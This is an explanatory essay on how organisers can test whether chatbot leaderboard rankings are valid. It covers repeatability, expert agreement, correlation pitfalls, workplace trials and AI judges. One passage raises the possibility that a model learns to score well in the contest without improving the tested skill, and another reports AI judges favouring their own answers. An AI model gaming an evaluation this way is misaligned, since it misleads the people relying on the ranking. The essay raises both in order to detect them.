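A customer who takes first place to mean "the best model for us" may be mistaken, because even honest votes only record which answers a group of visitors preferred. An organiser can test the customer's reading by checking whether the ranking repeats on new votes, whether experts agree with the voters about the same conversations, whether the ranking matches other measures of the same quality, and whether it predicts results in use. Repeatability comes first because a ranking that doesn't repeat can't reliably agree with anything else.

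### Repeating the ranking on new votes

The organiser can start with the votes it already has, dividing the voters at random into two halves, fitting a separate set of scores to each half's votes and comparing the two sets. It should divide the voters rather than the votes, because otherwise one person's habits would affect both sets of scores and make them look too similar.

Suppose a model's published score has a margin of ±6 points, and the votes are split into two equal halves that are scored separately. Each half has half the votes, so its margin is 6 × √2, or about ±8.5. The margin for the difference between the two scores is √(8.5² + 8.5²), or about ±12, which is twice the published margin. For about 95 per cent of models, the two scores should therefore differ by less than twice the model's published margin. If many more than 5 per cent of models exceed that limit, the votes are less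 independent than the formula assumes, and the published margins are too narrow.

The organiser can then compare votes from different months on models that haven't changed. If the random halves agree but the months don't, the voters, their requests or their standards have changed. For example, Chen and colleagues found harsher verdicts on Arena in 2024, although the order of the models stayed much the same.

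A simulation is a weaker test. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) generated artificial votes for models of known strength and found that the confidence intervals contained the true strengths about as often as they should. This confirms that the calculation works when votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the artificial votes did, but real votes may not.

### Expert verdicts on the same conversations

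If the ranking repeats, the voters have a stable preference, but they may be consistently missing something. To check for this, the organiser can give experts more time and a random sample of the same conversations, with the models' names and the voters' verdicts hidden.

Chiang and colleagues compared voters' choices with expert judgments on 160 randomly chosen battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, graduate students at Berkeley, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the voters 73 to 83 per cent of the time, and the researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

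Those figures are less impressive than they look, because almost everyone preferred GPT-4-Turbo. In the battles with Llama, voters chose it 81.2 per cent of the time and the first expert 89.4 per cent. Two people who voted at those rates without reading the answers would agree in

0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 75 per cent

of battles. The same calculation for the other pairs of raters gives this table:

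| Raters compared | Against Llama-2-13B: agreed | Expected by chance | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo: agreed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 73% | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 78% | 73% | 83% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 90% | 79% | 79% | 76% |

The calculation ignores ties, and counting them would probably lower the chance figures somewhat. Even so, in most of these comparisons voters agreed with the experts only a little more often than they would have by chance. A sample of battles between closely matched models would be a much better test.

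The voters picked the right winner, but by a smaller margin than the experts did. The voters' 81 per cent win rate against Llama corresponds to a lead of about 254 points on Arena's scale, while the two experts' figures correspond to about 370 and 330. Careless votes would have this effect because they pull every win rate towards 50 per cent. The researchers attribute most of the difference between voters and experts to voters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors. They attribute disagreements between the experts mostly to prompts with no right answer.

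An organiser who finds low agreement between experts and voters should check how often the experts agree among themselves. If they disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the voters, the question is probably a matter of taste. If they agree with each other but not with the voters, the organiser should ask for their reasons. A factual error that the voters missed is a reason to doubt the vote, but the experts' dislike of emoji isn't.

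A ranking can be reliable even when raters show low agreement on single conversations. Finch and colleagues note that one Amazon paper reported low agreement between Alexa users and Amazon employees, although Ram and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.93 between the two groups' rankings of the socialbots. Both findings can be true because the rankings average ratings over many conversations.

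The employees also had their own conversations with the bots, and Amazon asked them how coherent and engaging those were. The correlation of 0.93 therefore means that two groups of people, answering somewhat different questions, ranked the bots similarly. It isn't evidence that either group noticed everything an expert would. Amazon's other correlation of 0.93, between frequent users and all users, is even weaker evidence, because the frequent users were also counted among all users.

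### Other measures of the same quality

If a contest measures how well chatbots converse, its ranking should resemble the results of other tests of conversation. ConvAI2 is the best-documented case in which it didn't. The organisers used F1, the measure of shared words that a nonsense sentence could beat, and two others:

- *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about each next word in a real conversation. A value of 16 means that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words, so lower is better.
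- *Hits@1* is the percentage of times the model picks the real next reply from a list of 20. Guessing would score 5 per cent.

Dinan and colleagues report these results for the two leading teams:

| | Hugging Face | Lost in Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 16.28 | – |
| Hits@1 | 80.7% | 17.1% |
| F1 | 19.5 | 17.77 |
| Paid workers' enjoyment (1 to 4) | 2.68 | 3.11 |

Hugging Face was first on every automatic measure, but the workers scored it lower, by a statistically significant margin. The order stayed the same when the organisers adjusted the scores for how strict each worker was.

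Their explanation is that all the automatic measures test one reply at a time. The preceding conversation comes from two people, so a bot never has to continue a conversation that includes its own earlier replies. In real chats, bots repeated and contradicted themselves. One said it was a professional runner and then that it was "not very athletic". Another asked for a person's job after the person had mentioned it. Bots also had to balance asking questions with answering them.

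Only the balance of questions clearly separates the top two. By the organisers' counts, Hugging Face repeated itself less than the winner, Lost in Conversation, and 97 per cent of its replies were unique, compared with 86 per cent of the winner's. But it asked far too many questions, which the organisers tentatively blame for its defeat. They could have tested this explanation by limiting Hugging Face's questions and running the human evaluation again.

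The Hits@1 gap may also have arisen because Hugging Face's bot didn't use the skill that Hits@1 measures when it talked to the workers. Its model had a component for choosing among ready-made replies, which earned its most impressive score, but in conversation the bot wrote its own replies.

Among the six bots that people evaluated, the rank correlation between the automatic and human orders is −0.31. Six bots are too few for this to prove that the automatic tests were useless. If two rankings of n systems are unrelated, their correlation has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.45 for six systems. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error of 0.27 for its 15 models and cites advice to use at least ten.

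Rankings from votes and fixed tests still differ for newer systems. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer and found "striking ranking reversals" relative to fixed tests. Voters were influenced mainly by whether the agent did the task correctly. But they also gave agents vague instructions and work that spanned several applications, and they preferred agents that corrected their own mistakes, even among agents that completed a similar amount of work. A fixed test with precise instructions can miss these factors.

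A mismatch between the contest ranking and another measure shows that the two measure different things or that one is too noisy, but not which one is right. If a model rises in the contest ranking while its other scores stay the same, as in the training experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the organiser should check whether it has learned to do well in the contest without improving at the skill being tested.

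A match between a ranking and another measure is useful evidence only if the two are independent. Ram and colleagues combined six measures of socialbot quality, including coherence and range of topics, and found that the result had a correlation of 0.66 with user ratings. They took this as support for judging chatbots by large crowds. But they were partly comparing ratings with other ratings, because one of the six measures was the average rating from frequent users and another included ratings from users whom Amazon had asked to judge engagement.

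### Why a high correlation says little about the top ten

Suppose a contest and an expert panel both rank 100 chatbots. They agree exactly on places 11 to 100, but the panel puts the top ten in reverse order, so the contest's winner comes tenth. The usual formula for a rank correlation is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a chatbot's two ranks and n is the number of chatbots. The top ten have differences of 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, whose squares add up to 330. The correlation is 1 − 1,980 / 999,900 = 0.998. Among the top ten alone, it is −1.

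The overall figure is so high because the great majority of pairs match a good chatbot with a terrible one, and both rankings put the good one higher. These easy pairs don't help a buyer choose among the top ten.

The same problem applies to the rank correlation of 0.98 that Arena reported for AutoEval. With 40 models, the correlation would be 0.984 even if the top eight were reversed. Arena's accuracy figures, broken down by the size of the gap between models, are far more useful.

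Calculating a separate correlation for the top ten helps only a little. Its standard error would be about 0.33 if the rankings were unrelated, so even a correlation of 0.6 could be due to chance. The organiser will learn more by counting how often two measures agree on which of two neighbouring models is better. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) does this for a collection of fixed tests. It compares only models in the upper half of the list that are within three places of each other, and checks whether their scores on eight tests predict which will do better on a ninth.

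Some models are so close that neither measure can separate them, so a disagreement about their order isn't meaningful. LMSYS (2024) therefore proposed reporting two figures alongside a correlation. *Separability* is the percentage of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. The *agreement score* is an average over all pairs, where a pair counts as +1 if both measures separate it with confidence and agree on the order, −1 if both separate it with confidence but disagree, and 0 otherwise.

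The top ten chatbots form 45 pairs. Suppose two measures confidently agree on the order of 12 pairs, confidently disagree on 3, and leave the other 30 unsettled. The agreement score is then (12 − 3) / 45 = 0.2. The organiser should publish the three counts as well, because 27 agreements and 18 disagreements would also score 0.2 but show a much more serious conflict.

### Predicting results in use

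A ranking can pass all the earlier checks and still be a poor guide for a particular buyer. Voters and experts may agree that a model explains things best, while the buyer needs one that fills in forms without mistakes.

Few studies have compared models' competition rankings with their results at work. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effects of changes that companies make. For 11 models, the Arena text leaderboard put 60 per cent of the 55 possible pairs in the same order as the models' results on real company changes. Ranking the models by price per token did slightly better, at 67 per cent. The benchmark's own scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the results on real company changes.

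This is weak evidence against Arena. A random order of 11 models would usually get between about 27 and 73 per cent of pairs right, so 60 per cent is compatible both with no relationship and with a fairly useful one. The models in the middle also had nearly equal results on the real changes. Forecasting what happens to a company is also an unusual job, and Arena's operators don't claim that it measures this. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a high rank carries over to a specialised task.

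A buyer can check whether a higher-ranked model does better on the buyer's work by randomly assigning real tasks to two models. If a company's current chatbot resolves 70 per cent of customer complaints and a higher-ranked one would resolve 75 per cent, the company would need about 1,250 complaints for each chatbot to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It should decide beforehand what counts as resolved, preferably something it can observe later, such as the customer not writing again about the same problem.

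If the higher-ranked model does no better, the contest may still have measured a real difference between the models. The company's customers may differ from the contest's voters, or its work may depend on a skill that visitors rarely test. If the company knows which reason applies, it can reweight the votes or look at a different category before its next purchase.

### AI judges as a substitute

Experts and workplace trials are expensive, so organisers often ask a language model to compare the answers instead. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

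An AI judge's preference for its own answers can distort a ranking. At the rate Arena reported in September 2026, a model acting as judge chooses its own answers 70 per cent more often than people do. If people choose a model's answers in 40 per cent of its battles, the model itself would choose them in 68 per cent. That would move it from 70 points behind its opponents to 131 points ahead.

Hiding the names doesn't solve the problem of judges preferring their own answers. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, note that leading models can tell their own answers from others' without labels. The preference can also come from ignorance as well as favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* points out that a judge often prefers its own answer on questions that it got wrong. A judge that believes a false date will accept it in its own answer, and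 might accept it just as readily in another model's. The paper separates the two causes by comparing how the judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. Either cause can distort a ranking by raising the judge's own model, but a judge that doesn't know the right answer needs reference material rather than better disguised answers.

AI judges also share some of the public's weaknesses. According to Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026), Google's guidance on auditing these judges warns that they may favour long answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and change their verdict when the answers appear in a different order. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes an experiment by Microsoft and Yonsei University in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reversed its choice in 39.4 per cent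 of cases after researchers recast answers as comprehensive lists. If voters and an AI judge both favour lists, their agreement isn't independent support for the ranking.

An AI judge can also be very consistent without matching human voters. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compares two ways of ranking models with an AI judge. One compares every model with a single fixed opponent, the "anchor", and the other compares every pair of models, which takes more comparisons. With a dozen different anchors, the anchor-based rankings put 95 to 98 per cent of pairs in the same order as the every-pair ranking, but they matched Arena's human ranking for only 71 to 77 per cent of pairs.

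AI judges are most useful for finding conversations that people should check. If an organiser uses them for scores, it should show them each pair of answers in both orders, leave out judges from the same company as either competitor, and compare their verdicts with experts' on a sample from each provider. A program like AutoEval can't replace these checks, because it learns to imitate the voters and will repeat any mistake they make consistently.

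### What a short blind comparison cannot establish

A chatbot that gives one dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations would give ten a day on a service with a million daily conversations, but a contest will rarely catch one. If n conversations pass without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. In November 2026 the first model on Arena's text leaderboard had 4,273 votes. Even if none of those battles had contained a dangerous answer, the true rate could have been as high as one in 1,400. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 conversations, and somebody would have to recognise every failure. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their votes measured helpfulness but not safety. Testers can look for rare failures much more efficiently by choosing requests likely to cause them.

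Votes also can't establish that an answer is correct when the user can't check it. Arena's factuality study found that preference scores had risen for nearly all providers, but only OpenAI's models had become steadily more factual. Google's most factual Gemini models in July 2026 were still the 2.5 models, although newer ones had replaced them. So a provider's rising score is not evidence that its models make fewer mistakes. Answers to legal and government questions had the lowest proportion of true claims, and few visitors could check an answer about their tenancy or taxes before voting.

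Votes also come too early to measure the effects of long use. The conversations that decided ConvAI2 lasted only four to six turns. The organisers thought the winner's habit of reusing replies probably didn't affect its scores, but might tire people who used a product regularly. A blind vote after one answer is even less able to show whether a student learns less after a term of homework help, or whether a lonely person sees friends less often after months with a companion chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to different chatbots, or to none, follow them for that long, and measure their exam results or time spent with friends, because users may like a chatbot that does them no good.
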